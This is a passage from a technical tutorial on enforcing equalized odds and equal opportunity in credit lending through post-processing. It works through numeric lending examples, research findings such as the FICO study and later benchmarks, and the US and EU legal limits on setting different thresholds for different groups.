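Equal opportunity drops the FPR equation from the program. The bank can close the TPR gap by lowering group 0's rate from 80% or raising group 1's from 40%. Lowering group 0's TPR by one point rejects 5 more repayers and 2.5 more defaulters, adding a net 2.5 errors. Raising group 1's by one point approves 3 more repayers and 10.5 more defaulters, adding a net 7.5. The solution with the fewest errors therefore leaves group 1 unchanged and lowers group 0's TPR to 40% by keeping each of its approvals with probability 0.5.

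This produces 650 errors, 50 fewer than under equalized odds, as expected from a weaker requirement. But 200 repayers in group 0 lose their loans and nobody in group 1 gains one, so this is levelling down without benefiting anyone. Raising group 1 to 80% instead would require approving two thirds of its rejected applicants and produce 850 errors, more than rejecting everyone would.

The bank could also keep both conditions but loosen them. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) let the groups' rates differ by up to a chosen tolerance, and the problem remains a linear program for criteria such as equalized odds. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the equal opportunity solution is one of the best available, since its FPRs of 20% and 10% are within that tolerance.

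### When the group labels are wrong

The bank may have to calculate the four probabilities from guessed or badly recorded groups. Awasthi and colleagues study a bank that has some wrong group labels in its past data but knows each new applicant's true group. They prove that post-processing cannot widen either gap under two conditions. Among people with the same outcome and true group, mislabelling must be unrelated to the model's prediction, and for each outcome, the two groups' mislabelling rates must add up to no more than 1.

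Suppose 20% of the group labels in the lending sample are wrong at random, which meets both conditions. The two groups then look more alike than they are, and the program corrects too little. It gives k₀ = 0.77 and s₁ = 0.12, where the correct values are 0.625 and 0.167. When the bank applies them to people's true groups, the TPR gap falls from 40 points to 14 and the FPR gap from 30 to 10, but a bank that checked the result with the same faulty labels would think both gaps were gone. If either condition fails, post-processing can leave a larger gap than it started with, and Awasthi and colleagues find that even a moderate failure can cause this.

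### Decisions by coin flip

Under the equalized odds solution, 1,410 of the 2,000 decisions depend partly on chance. Only the 400 applicants in group 0 whom the model rejects and the 190 in group 1 whom it approves have a fixed result. Two people in group 0 with identical files, both approved by the model, can receive different final decisions.

Some randomness is unavoidable here. Without it, each group has only the four corner points, and the two groups share only "reject everyone" and "approve everyone". Tang and Zhang show more generally that a deterministic classifier can satisfy equalized odds only if the data meet rather restrictive conditions.

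Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, object that a person's odds depend on their group. They write about scores, but the objection applies equally to yes/no classifiers. Here, an applicant in group 0 has either a 0% or a 62.5% chance of a yes, and an applicant in group 1 has either a 16.7% or a 100% chance. Nobody can get the other group's odds, however good their application.

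A lottery also needs rules about who draws and how often. Tang and Zhang warn that people can misuse a random predictor until its results are no longer random. If a rejected applicant in group 1 can reapply every month and gets a new draw each time, the chance of approval within a year is 1 − (5/6)¹², or 89%. A loan officer who can rerun the program can also get new draws. The bank should draw once per applicant and record it.

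The software needs checking too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that identical runs of Fairlearn's post-processing tool gave different outputs, even though the author had fixed the random seed (the number that makes a computer's random draws repeatable) in every underlying model. The tool was also making random draws at the prediction step, and the results became repeatable only when he set a seed there.

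AIF360 shuffles the approved and rejected applicants in a batch and changes the decisions for a fixed number of each, rounded down, instead of flipping a coin for each person. It would withdraw 225 of group 0's 600 approvals. But if the bank submits applicants one at a time, 0.375 of one approval rounds down to zero, and the code returns the original model's decisions unchanged.

If the bank can get the score behind each yes/no prediction, it can limit the lottery to applicants whose scores fall between two thresholds.

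## Post-processing a score with group thresholds

A yes/no output doesn't distinguish an applicant who is almost certain to repay from one who barely passed, so post-processing must give both the same chance of approval. With a score, the bank can tell them apart and choose a threshold for each group.

Suppose the vendor now supplies its scores for the same two groups of 1,000 applicants. Its model had been approving everyone who scored 60 or more. The bank can count the repayers and defaulters at or above each possible threshold to find the error rates it would have had with that threshold.

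| Approve scores of | Group 0: FPR | Group 0: TPR | Group 1: FPR | Group 1: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 10% | 50% | 2% | 9% |
| 70 or more | 20% | 70% | 5% | 22% |
| 60 or more (the vendor's choice) | 40% | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 or more | 70% | 92% | 20% | 60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### The region under each curve

Joining a group's five points with straight lines gives its ROC curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the bank rejects everyone. As the threshold falls, each repayer approved moves the curve up and each defaulter approved moves it right. With a useful score, most of the first people approved are repayers, so the curve climbs steeply before flattening towards the top right, where the bank approves everyone.

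As with the yes/no rules, the bank can choose at random between two thresholds, which lets it reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. If a curve has a dent, a straight line across the dent gives better rates than the curve, so Hardt and colleagues replace the dent with that line before defining the region. A yes/no prediction gives each group's region only one useful corner, and each extra threshold can add another.

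As before, the groups' shared point must lie in both regions. At any given FPR, the highest TPR the groups can share is that of the group with the lowest curve there. Across all FPRs, these TPRs form the *pointwise minimum* of the curves, which is in effect the ROC curve of the best equalized odds predictor. If the curves cross, different groups set the limit at different FPRs. In the example, group 1 sets the limit at every FPR because its curve is always lower.

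At a shared point, the bank makes 800 × (1 − TPR) + 1,200 × FPR errors, as before. Along group 1's curve, errors are lowest at the threshold of 50, where the FPR is 20% and the TPR is 60%. The bank then rejects 320 repayers and approves 240 defaulters, for 560 errors. With only the yes/no decisions, the lowest it could reach was 700 errors.

### Two thresholds and a coin flip

Group 1 reaches the shared point with a single threshold of 50, but no single threshold gets group 0 there. A threshold of 70 gives group 0 the required FPR of 20%, but its TPR is then 70%, which is too high. The shared point is below group 0's curve, so the bank has to ignore some of the score's information about group 0, which it can do with a coin flip.

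On the chart, the line from group 0's point at 80 to its point at 60 passes through the shared point a third of the way along. The bank therefore approves everyone in group 0 with 80 or more, rejects everyone below 60, and approves those in between with probability 1/3:

FPR = 10% + 1/3 × 30% = 20%

TPR = 50% + 1/3 × 30% = 60%

This lottery covers 300 applicants, compared with 1,410 when the bank had only yes/no predictions. With a fine-grained score, any line through the shared point that cuts group 0's curve twice gives another pair of thresholds that works. In their case study, Hardt and colleagues pick the pair with the fewest people between the two thresholds.

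Compared with a single threshold of 70, the lottery still makes group 0 worse off without helping group 1. It rejects 50 more of group 0's repayers and approves the same number of its defaulters.

Randomizing between two thresholds also ignores differences in score between them. Small and colleagues calculated thresholds for American credit scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. White people with scores from 25 up to 50 have a 50% chance of approval, although someone at 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default as someone at 49.5. A White person at 24.5 has no chance of approval, but is only 1.03 times as likely to default as one at 25. For Black people, the thresholds are 23.5 and 85, with a 97.2% chance of approval in between.

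They instead propose a chance of approval that rises smoothly with the score. This amounts to a lottery over many thresholds rather than two, so it can reach the same shared point. In their test on the credit data, it barely changed accuracy or the gap in error rates, and a white person with a score of 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one with a score of 25. A bank that must randomize has little reason to prefer the flat lottery, except that it is easier to explain.

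Allowing a small gap can remove the need for a lottery. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which a tolerance of 5 percentage points is enough. The lending example needs a tolerance of 10 points. With thresholds of 70 for group 0 and 50 for group 1, the FPRs are equal, the TPRs are 70% and 60%, and the bank makes 510 errors.

If the bank only minimised errors, it would choose thresholds of 70 and 60, make 500 errors, and have a TPR gap of 30 points. Narrowing that gap to 10 points adds 10 errors, and closing it completely adds another 50. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove a general version of this pattern in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. For a family of measures that includes the TPR gap, each further reduction of the same size adds more error than the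 last.

### One threshold per group for equal opportunity

For equal opportunity, the bank can draw a horizontal line across the chart and use the point where the line meets each group's curve. The bank has no reason to use a point below a curve, because moving left to the curve at the same height lowers the FPR and leaves the TPR unchanged. Each point on a curve corresponds to one threshold, so the bank doesn't need a coin flip and only has to choose the height of the line.

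In the example, the best TPR is 60%. Group 1's threshold is again 50, and group 0's is partway through the 70s, where its FPR is about 15%. The bank makes 535 errors, 25 fewer than under equalized odds, because it no longer approves the 25 defaulters in group 0 whom it approved by lottery only to match group 1's FPR.

This assumes the score is fine-grained enough for the bank to reach any TPR it wants. If many people share the score at the threshold, approving all of them may push the TPR above the target, and rejecting all of them may leave it below. Zeng and colleagues show that the best classifier must then randomize among people at the threshold.

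### Running the procedure

1. Collect the score, group and outcome of past applicants whose records the vendor did not use for training. A table counting repayers and defaulters at each score in each group is enough, so the bank needs neither the model nor the applicants' other features.
2. Set the cost of approving a defaulter and of rejecting a repayer. To get the total cost at a shared point, multiply the FPR by the number of defaulters and their cost, and 1 − TPR by the number of repayers and theirs. The formula Hardt and colleagues print for scores leaves out the numbers of defaulters and repayers, but Cruz and Hardt weight the two terms by the shares of each.
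3. Calculate each group's FPR and TPR at every threshold, draw the curves, and bridge any dents.
4. Find the cheapest point. For equalized odds, search along the pointwise minimum of the curves. For equal opportunity, search over the shared TPR. Either way the cost falls and then rises, so the bank can compare two values inside the range, discard the part beyond the worse one, and repeat. If it allows a tolerance, it can use Cruz and Hardt's Python package, error-parity, to solve the linear program.
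5. Convert the point into thresholds. A group whose curve passes through the point needs one. Any other group needs two, and its chance of approval between them is (target FPR − FPR at the upper threshold) ÷ (FPR at the lower threshold − FPR at the upper threshold).
6. Check both rates in every group, before and after the adjustment, on applicants who played no part in training or in setting the thresholds.
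7. For each new applicant, look up the score and group. If the score falls between two thresholds, draw once and record the result.

The last step applies different thresholds to different groups. Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, a worked example for the Python library, warns that some fairness interventions may be illegal under anti-discrimination law.

### The FICO case study

In their credit-score study, Hardt and colleagues use race as the protected attribute, with four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and Black. They call the scores FICO scores, after the scores American lenders use most widely, but the data are TransRisk scores from the credit bureau TransUnion.

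The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which used the credit records of 301,536 people from June 2003, updated in December 2004. According to its tables, only 232,467 of them had a score, and 174,047 of those also had a recorded outcome and one of the four races, which this analysis needs. In this last group, the share who fell at least 90 days behind on any account was 12% for Asian people, 14% for white people, 23% for Hispanic people and 36% for Black people.

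Hardt and colleagues imagine a lender that profits from lending at a given score only if at least 82% of borrowers with that score do not default, a figure they chose to match the 620 cut-off. Such a lender loses about 4.6 times (82/18) as much on a defaulter as it gains on a borrower who repays. Hardt and colleagues then calculate the most profitable thresholds under five rules.

| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
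|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The 82% point in each group | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everyone, at the overall 82% point | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, with equal TPRs | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group, with a lottery in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group, with equal approval rates | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule gives up almost no profit, but among people who would not default, Black people are much less likely to qualify under it than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reverses this disparity.

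Equalized odds gives up 19.8% of the maximum profit, 2.75 times the 7.2% that equal opportunity gives up. As in the example, this is because the score predicts default most accurately for the majority group, here white people. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use that accuracy to turn away more white defaulters while approving the same share of white repayers. Equalized odds rules this out because every group's FPR must also match, so the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. The lender also lends more cautiously under equalized odds, and repayers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

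These percentages describe a lender simulated from aggregate data: each group's size and score distribution, and the default rate at each score. Hardt and colleagues could move thresholds but not retrain the score, so the study cannot show how much a better model would have reduced the cost. They also chose the broad definition of default because it shows the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly, so a mortgage lender should not expect the same percentages.

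The race labels are uncertain too. They come from the Social Security application form, which before 1981 offered only "White", "Black" and "Other". For people who applied only before then, the Federal Reserve used a statistical model to estimate which of the later categories they would have chosen.

### Who pays for poor prediction

A lender with no fairness constraint may decide that improving its predictions for a small, badly predicted group is not worth the effort. Repayers in that group then lose loans because the score can't identify them, and they have no way to improve the model. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria shift this burden to the lender, which can collect better data. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of repayers in the badly predicted group as in the others, and so to accept more defaulters there. Equalized odds gives it a much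 stronger incentive to improve its predictions, because one badly predicted group limits how accurate its decisions can be in all the others.

The two-group example makes it possible to measure the incentive. Suppose the bank improves the score until group 1's curve matches group 0's.

| Errors | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the present score | 500 | 535 | 560 |
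| With the improved score | 470 | 480 | 480 |
| Saved by the improvement | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| Saved if group 1 had 100 people, not 1,000 | 3 | 14 | 53 |

With no constraint, shrinking group 1 to a tenth of its size also cuts the bank's reward for improving that group's predictions to a tenth. Under equalized odds, the reward falls only to about two thirds of what it was. This supports the claim that small groups would get more attention under equalized odds.

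The claim that the lender bears the cost is less well supported. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* examines thresholds that give repayers in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods the same chance of a loan as repayers elsewhere. These thresholds also raise the FPR in the poorer neighbourhoods, so more people there borrow and default, and they may then face debt collectors, court action and a lower credit score. In the example, equalized odds gives loans to 60 more repayers and 70 more defaulters in group 1 than the vendor's decisions did. In group 0, 100 repayers lose their loans, and they are no more able to improve the model than group 1 is.

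The incentive to predict better under equalized odds is also limited to the worst-predicted group. Group 0's region already contains the shared point, so the bank gains nothing by predicting group 0 better. It could switch to cheaper, less accurate data on group 0 without losing anything, as long as group 0's curve stayed above group 1's.

A lender can also respond by lending less. If approving a defaulter cost the example bank 82/18 times as much as rejecting a repayer, its cheapest way to satisfy equalized odds would be to reject everyone in both groups. Without the constraint, it would still lend to people in group 0 with scores of 80 or more. Improving the score for group 1 is worthwhile only if it costs less than the profit the bank would otherwise give up, which may not be the case for a small lender.

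Credit scores remained less accurate for some groups long after 2003. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) finds that a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts later defaults 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. The study included applicants whom lenders had turned down by checking whether they defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. The finding fits the view that lenders do not close the gap on their own, but it does not show that an equalized odds rule would make them close it.

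## When post-processing is the right tool, and what it costs

Besides moving thresholds, a bank that finds unequal error rates can alter the training data before it fits the model (pre-processing) or build the fairness requirement into training (in-processing). Post-processing takes the least work because it leaves both the data and the model alone. Cruz and Hardt write that the method prompted hundreds of papers claiming to improve on it. The room for improvement depends mainly on how good the score is.

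### What a perfect score would guarantee

The Bayes optimal regressor is a score equal to the true probability that an applicant repays, given the group and everything in the file. No bank has such a score, but it is a useful benchmark. Hardt and colleagues prove that a predictor derived from this score and the group alone can match the best equalized odds predictor that uses every feature in the file. A bank with a perfect score would therefore gain nothing by building fairness into the training.

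The proof shows how to copy any fair classifier, however elaborate, using only the score, the group and chance. Suppose the original uses an applicant's whole file, and a young applicant whose perfect score is 0.7 comes in. The bank randomly picks another young applicant who scored 0.7 and gives the new applicant the decision the original would make on that person's file. All young applicants who score 0.7 have the same 70% chance of repaying, so nothing else in their files helps predict repayment. Swapping the files leaves each group's TPR and FPR unchanged, so the copy is as fair as the original and makes as many errors. The same argument covers equal opportunity and every other oblivious criterion.

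Real scores are estimates, so Hardt and colleagues also work out how much a bank can lose by starting from an imperfect one. They first define a distance between the bank's score and the perfect score. Take one group, one outcome and one threshold, such as young repayers and 0.5. Find the share of these people who are above the threshold on each score, and subtract. The distance is the largest difference over all thresholds, groups and outcomes. If 62% of young repayers are above 0.5 on the bank's score and 60% on the perfect score, and no other comparison differs by more, the distance is 0.02. The guarantee is then

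cost of the derived predictor ≤ cost of the best equalized odds predictor + 2√2 × distance,

where the cost is an average per applicant and no single mistake costs more than 1. The factor comes from the ROC chart. A distance of d moves each group's point by at most √2 × d, finding a point that both groups can still share raises this to 2d, and converting a shift on the chart into a cost multiplies it by at most √2.

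With a distance of 0.02, the bank could make up to 5.7 extra errors per 100 applicants. That guarantee is loose, since equalized odds added only 3 errors per 100 in the two-group lending example. To guarantee less than 1 extra error per 100, the distance would have to be under 0.004, which nobody can check because the perfect score isn't available. The distance also depends on the worst-predicted group, so it can be large for a score that is excellent for most applicants but poor for a small group. The theorem is more useful as advice to make the score as accurate as possible in every group before adjusting the thresholds.

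### When a good model post-processes badly

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that the best model in its class can still be a terrible starting point for post-processing. Srebro co-wrote both this paper and the one with the guarantee. The construction can be recast as a lending example with 1,000 applicants, where the only feature besides group is whether the applicant paid past bills on time.

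| | Repay | Default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, paid on time | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| Group 1, paid late | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Group 0, paid on time | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Group 0, paid late | 10 | 360 | 3% |

The yes/no classifier with the fewest errors approves everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0, which produces 100 errors. Because everyone in a group has the same prediction, the bank can post-process this classifier to satisfy equalized odds only by giving all applicants the same chance of approval, which produces 500 errors. Approving everyone who paid on time also satisfies equalized odds, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, and produces only 200 errors.

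This does not contradict the theorem, which starts from the perfect score in the last column of the table. If the bank keeps those probabilities, it can approve group 1 applicants at 90% or more and group 0 applicants at 30% or more, which selects exactly the people who paid on time. The yes/no classifier loses this information because it rounds every probability to 0 or 1. Training with the hinge loss, the objective used for support vector machines, causes the same problem.

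Woodworth and colleagues' other example does start from a score. Suppose the bank wants a simple scorecard with only one feature. Group membership is the most accurate choice. A score of 90% for group 1 and 10% for group 0 has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for a score based on payment history. Post-processing can then use only group membership, so it again produces a lottery, although a scorecard based on payment history would have satisfied equalized odds. The group-based score is 0.8 away from the perfect score, so the guarantee allows an extra loss of more than 2 when the worst possible loss is 1.

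Both examples depend on group membership predicting repayment better than any other input the model may use. In the table, 90% of one group and 10% of the other repay. In the Federal Reserve's credit data, the widest gap between races was 88% versus 64%. But a bank that stores only yes/no decisions, or restricts its model to a few features, could have a milder version of the problem.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the bank must account for fairness during training, but their method still ends with post-processing. It trains a classifier under a loose equalized odds constraint on half of the data, then uses the other half to correct the remaining violations. They also prove that finding the best fair yes/no classifier is computationally intractable in general, and propose a weaker condition that makes efficient training possible for linear models.

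### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested whether such cases arise in practice. Their main experiments used the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey for five prediction tasks, covering income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, moving house and employment. Each task included 0.6 to 2.3 million people, and the protected attribute was race, with four groups. For each task they trained 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms, or 1,000 models. Four algorithms were standard ones, and the other 16 combined these with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods.

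Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes had confounded earlier comparisons. One was that researchers often required exact equality from post-processing while rival methods achieved only approximate equality, which reduces accuracy less. They corrected for this by post-processing to a range of tolerances, in steps of one percentage point.

Researchers had also compared methods built on different base models, so a new method might win only because its underlying score was better. To address this, Cruz and Hardt introduced *unprocessing*, which takes a model trained for fairness and gives each group the threshold that maximizes the model's accuracy, with no fairness constraint. The resulting accuracy measures the quality of the underlying score. For each task, they picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data and post-processed only that model.

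At every size of gap, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 models on test data, within the 95% confidence intervals. The result held on all five tasks, in repeat experiments with only the two largest groups, and on a medical expenditure survey. The experiments covered 11,000 trained models across 11 scenarios and six datasets.

Fairness-aware training can still be useful despite this result. On three of the five tasks, the model with the best score came from a pre-processing or in-processing method. Extra computing may explain some of this, since one in-processing method took about ten times as long to train as the plain model. These methods helped by producing a better score, to which thresholds were then applied to satisfy equalized odds.

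The winning models all used gradient boosting, which sums many small decision trees and does very well on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt think its scores are probably close to optimal on these tasks, which would explain why Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples did not appear. They did not test images or text, and they had plenty of data for setting thresholds, which many lenders lack for their smaller groups.

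### The 2026 tests

Post-processing may do at least as well as the alternatives and still not improve on making no adjustment. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* compares models before and after applying Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a standard tool for setting group thresholds. It covers eight evaluations from seven data sources, since two use the same law school data. These are the equalized odds gaps before and after the adjustment, in percentage points.

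| Evaluation (protected attribute) | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 70.1 → 65.4 | 68.6 → 73.1 | 100 → 65.9 |
| Census income (race) | 72.8 → 31.4 | 73.2 → 83.6 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| Law school (race) | 54.3 → 6.0 | not tested | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| Law school, other set-up (race) | 54.3 → 6.1 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
| Student maths results (sex) | 20.4 → 18.8 | 26.3 → 18.0 | 31.4 → 11.4 |
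| Use of medical care (race) | 3.4 → 3.0 | 5.3 → 7.1 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
| Lending Club loans (income band) | 3.8 → 4.7 | not tested | 5.3 → 4.9 |
| Farm loans (business type) | 0.5 → 4.7 | not tested | 7.3 → 17.7 |

The gap narrowed in 15 of the 21 cases and widened in six. It narrowed in 12 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, but in only three of the seven where it started below 10 points. The worst result in that lower range was for farm loans with gradient boosting, where the gap grew from 7 points to 18. The adjustment also widened the gap for all three models on a credit card dataset, where the gaps had been under 2 points.

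Some of the harm comes from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data include seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a single person can make a group's error rate 0% or 100%, and the gap depends on the most extreme groups. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduces the starting gap for gradient boosting on COMPAS from 100 points to 30.

Another cause is setting thresholds on the model's training records. A random forest, which averages many large decision trees, fits those records almost perfectly, so thresholds that look right on them are wrong for new people. The study shows this for demographic parity. On the student data, the tool widened the random forest's gap from 24 points to 36 when it used training records, but cut it to under 1 point when it used records held back from training. Cruz and Hardt kept their validation data separate and used only the four largest racial groups,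 which helps explain why their results look much better.

The tool's objective also matters. The study had it maximise balanced accuracy, which, like AIF360's objective, gives repayers and defaulters equal total weight. On the Lending Club data, the gradient boosting model had predicted default for under 4% of borrowers. After the adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% in every income band, although only 20% defaulted. Low-income borrowers were no longer flagged more often than others, but only because the tool flagged borrowers in every band far more often.

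Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested a harder setting, training models on artificial records generated to protect privacy. The generator satisfies *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect its output. Meeting this limit requires adding noise, which often harms small groups most. The study compared eight fairness methods on four datasets, with three types of model, 12 privacy levels and 20 random repetitions.

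Overall, the fairness methods narrowed the TPR gap between groups in 73% of 20,998 paired comparisons, by 12 points on average. They narrowed the accuracy gap in only 40%, and on average widened it by 2 points. On a measure that combines predictive performance with the size of the gap, the better of two post-processing methods beat the best pre-processing method in 73% of 11,088 comparisons and the best in-processing method in 79%. One of the two was Hardt and colleagues' method for yes/no predictions.

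Post-processing had one advantage in this comparison, because its adjustments used real held-out records while the models trained on artificial ones. Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the test with privacy-protected records for the adjustments and reached the same conclusion. But they measured only the TPR gap, so their results are evidence about equal opportunity, not equalized odds as a whole.

### Similar applicants, different chances

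Aggregate benchmarks do not show what happens to individuals. *Individual fairness* requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Small and colleagues express this as a limit on how much the chance of approval may change per point of score. The lottery between two thresholds breaks any such limit because the chance jumps at each threshold. The single cut-off used in ordinary lending also breaks it, because the chance jumps from 0% to 100%.

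The smooth alternative to the lottery removes the jumps in approval probability, but it helps some groups much more than others. In the American credit data, with scores from 0 to 100, one extra point raises a white applicant's chance of approval by at most 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the curve. For a Black applicant the maximum is between 9 and 42 percentage points, so one point can still change the chance of approval sharply. Hispanic applicants have the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point, so they get a single cut-off at 30 and no smoothing.

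A bank can also limit how many people the adjustment affects. When several combinations of thresholds and lotteries reach the same error rates, Jiang and Dobriban choose the one expected to change the fewest of the original model's decisions. They warn that threshold estimates can be very sensitive to noise when samples are small.

### Wrong or missing group data

When some group labels in the past data are wrong, Awasthi and colleagues' guarantee depends on the mislabelling being unrelated to the model's prediction. They suggest that this is plausible if the bank guesses race from surnames and predicts repayment from income. It is much less plausible if the bank guesses race from addresses and the credit model also uses them. They advise against post-processing if the bank expects this condition to fail.

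Assigning new applicants to the wrong group can make error rates unequal even when the thresholds are right. In the two-group lending example, suppose the bank has the correct probabilities for a yes/no classifier but puts a random 20% of each group's new applicants in the wrong group. The TPR gap is then 12 points and the FPR gap 9, instead of zero, though both are still much smaller than the original gaps of 40 and 30.

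*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) gives a method for when the bank has only a deliberately scrambled version of each person's group. Applying Hardt and colleagues' procedure directly to the scrambled labels does not ensure equalized odds for the true groups. The method instead starts with a model that uses no group data, which lets the bank estimate the model's error rates for the true groups by correcting for the scrambling. It then solves a modified linear program that equalizes those rates. The correction requires the scrambling to follow a known rule, and a bank that guesses race from surnames has no such rule for its errors.

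### Legal limits on group thresholds

A lender that sets a different threshold for each group treats people differently because of their group, which American law calls disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral falls harder on one group without adequate justification. A plaintiff might use a gap in error rates to argue disparate impact, but a lender that closes the gap with group thresholds risks a claim of disparate treatment.

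The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status or age in any part of a credit transaction. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is more explicit. Since 1991, it has barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Fear of a disparate impact lawsuit does not automatically excuse treating people differently by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a fire department that had refused to promote white firefighters because it feared such a lawsuit.

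Federal pressure to close gaps has weakened. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, agencies must give disparate impact cases low priority, and the attorney general must examine whether federal law overrides state rules. The White House objects in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that disparate impact requires race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes, a description that fits group-specific thresholds well.

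Because an executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule a court, disparate impact remains part of Title VII and of the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages. For other credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The amendment, in force since July 21, 2026, removes the "effects test", the rule's name for disparate impact. The deleted wording dates back to 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critique, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

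The same amendment narrows special purpose credit programs, the main way a lender could openly favour a disadvantaged group. It prohibits or restricts targeting these programs by characteristics such as race, sex or religion, as Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains.

Lenders may also be unable to collect the group data that post-processing needs. Regulation B generally bars them from asking applicants their race or sex. The main exception is home loans, for which it requires them to ask. Small-business lending was becoming another exception under Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, but KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the CFPB has narrowed that rule. A credit card lender will therefore usually have only guesses about applicants' race and sex.

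European Union law still prohibits indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids both direct and indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in access to publicly available goods and services, though it lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantage. If a private bank chose to set a different threshold for each ethnic group, the thresholds would be hard to defend against a claim of direct discrimination unless national law authorised them. The General Data Protection Regulation also prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health, with limited exceptions.

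The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for high-risk systems, including those that score individuals' credit. Their providers may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This exception suits an audit or a retraining run better than group thresholds, which require knowing every new applicant's group for as long as the system operates.

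In both jurisdictions, a lender therefore has a reason to prefer a single rule for everyone and to use group data only to build and test it. Such a rule can satisfy equalized odds, as approving everyone who paid on time does in Woodworth and colleagues' example, but a good one may not exist for a given dataset. Using group data to choose the rule may also raise legal questions.

### Choosing a remedy

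Post-process the score if:

- the gap is large compared with its margin of error;
- the score comes from a flexible model that uses all the relevant features, or the bank cannot retrain it;
- each group has enough repayers and defaulters, in records that did not train the model, to set its thresholds;
- the bank knows each new applicant's group and may lawfully use it.

Retrain if:

- the bank has only yes/no decisions, or a score restricted to a few features, and can get at the training data;
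- the bank may use group data in development but not in individual decisions.

Gather better features, or more data, if:

- one group's ROC curve is well below the others, since even a perfect score built on the same features may leave that group badly predicted;
- a group is too small for the bank to measure its error rates or set its thresholds.

If the gap is already only a few points, check on held-out records that the adjustment really narrows it before changing anyone's decision.

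## Enforcing equalized odds across many groups and pairs of groups

The lending example has had two groups so far, but a lender that considers race, sex and age together can have dozens. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands combine into 40 groups, some of which will contain few people.

### Forty separate groups

Suppose each applicant belongs to exactly one cell. To enforce exact equality, the bank can pick one cell as a reference and require the other 39 to have the same TPR and FPR, since cells that exactly match the reference also match each other. This takes 2 × 39 = 78 equations. In general, K groups need 2(K − 1) equations.

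This shortcut fails once the bank allows a tolerance. If each cell may be up to 10 points from the reference, one cell's TPR can be 10 points above it and another's 10 points below, so the two differ by 20 points. The bank has to limit the gap between every pair of cells instead. Forty cells make 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs, and with two rates per pair there are 1,560 gaps.

The relaxed criterion gives each pair of groups, g and h, its own *slack*:

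|TPR of g − TPR of h| ≤ slack(g, h)

|FPR of g − FPR of h| ≤ slack(g, h)

With zero slack for every pair, this is equalized odds. A bank might allow more slack for pairs that include a small cell, because it can't measure their gaps precisely. The slacks for two pairs can also limit the gap for a third. If cells A and B may differ by at most 5 points, and B and C by at most 5, then A and C can't differ by more than 10, so a slack of 15 for that pair has no effect.

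Post-processing a yes/no model is still a linear program, now with two unknown probabilities per cell, or 80 in all. If every pair has the same slack, the bank can replace the 1,560 limits with two more unknowns, a floor for the TPR and a floor for the FPR, and require each rate in every cell to lie between its floor and that floor plus the slack.

### The weakest group sets the ceiling

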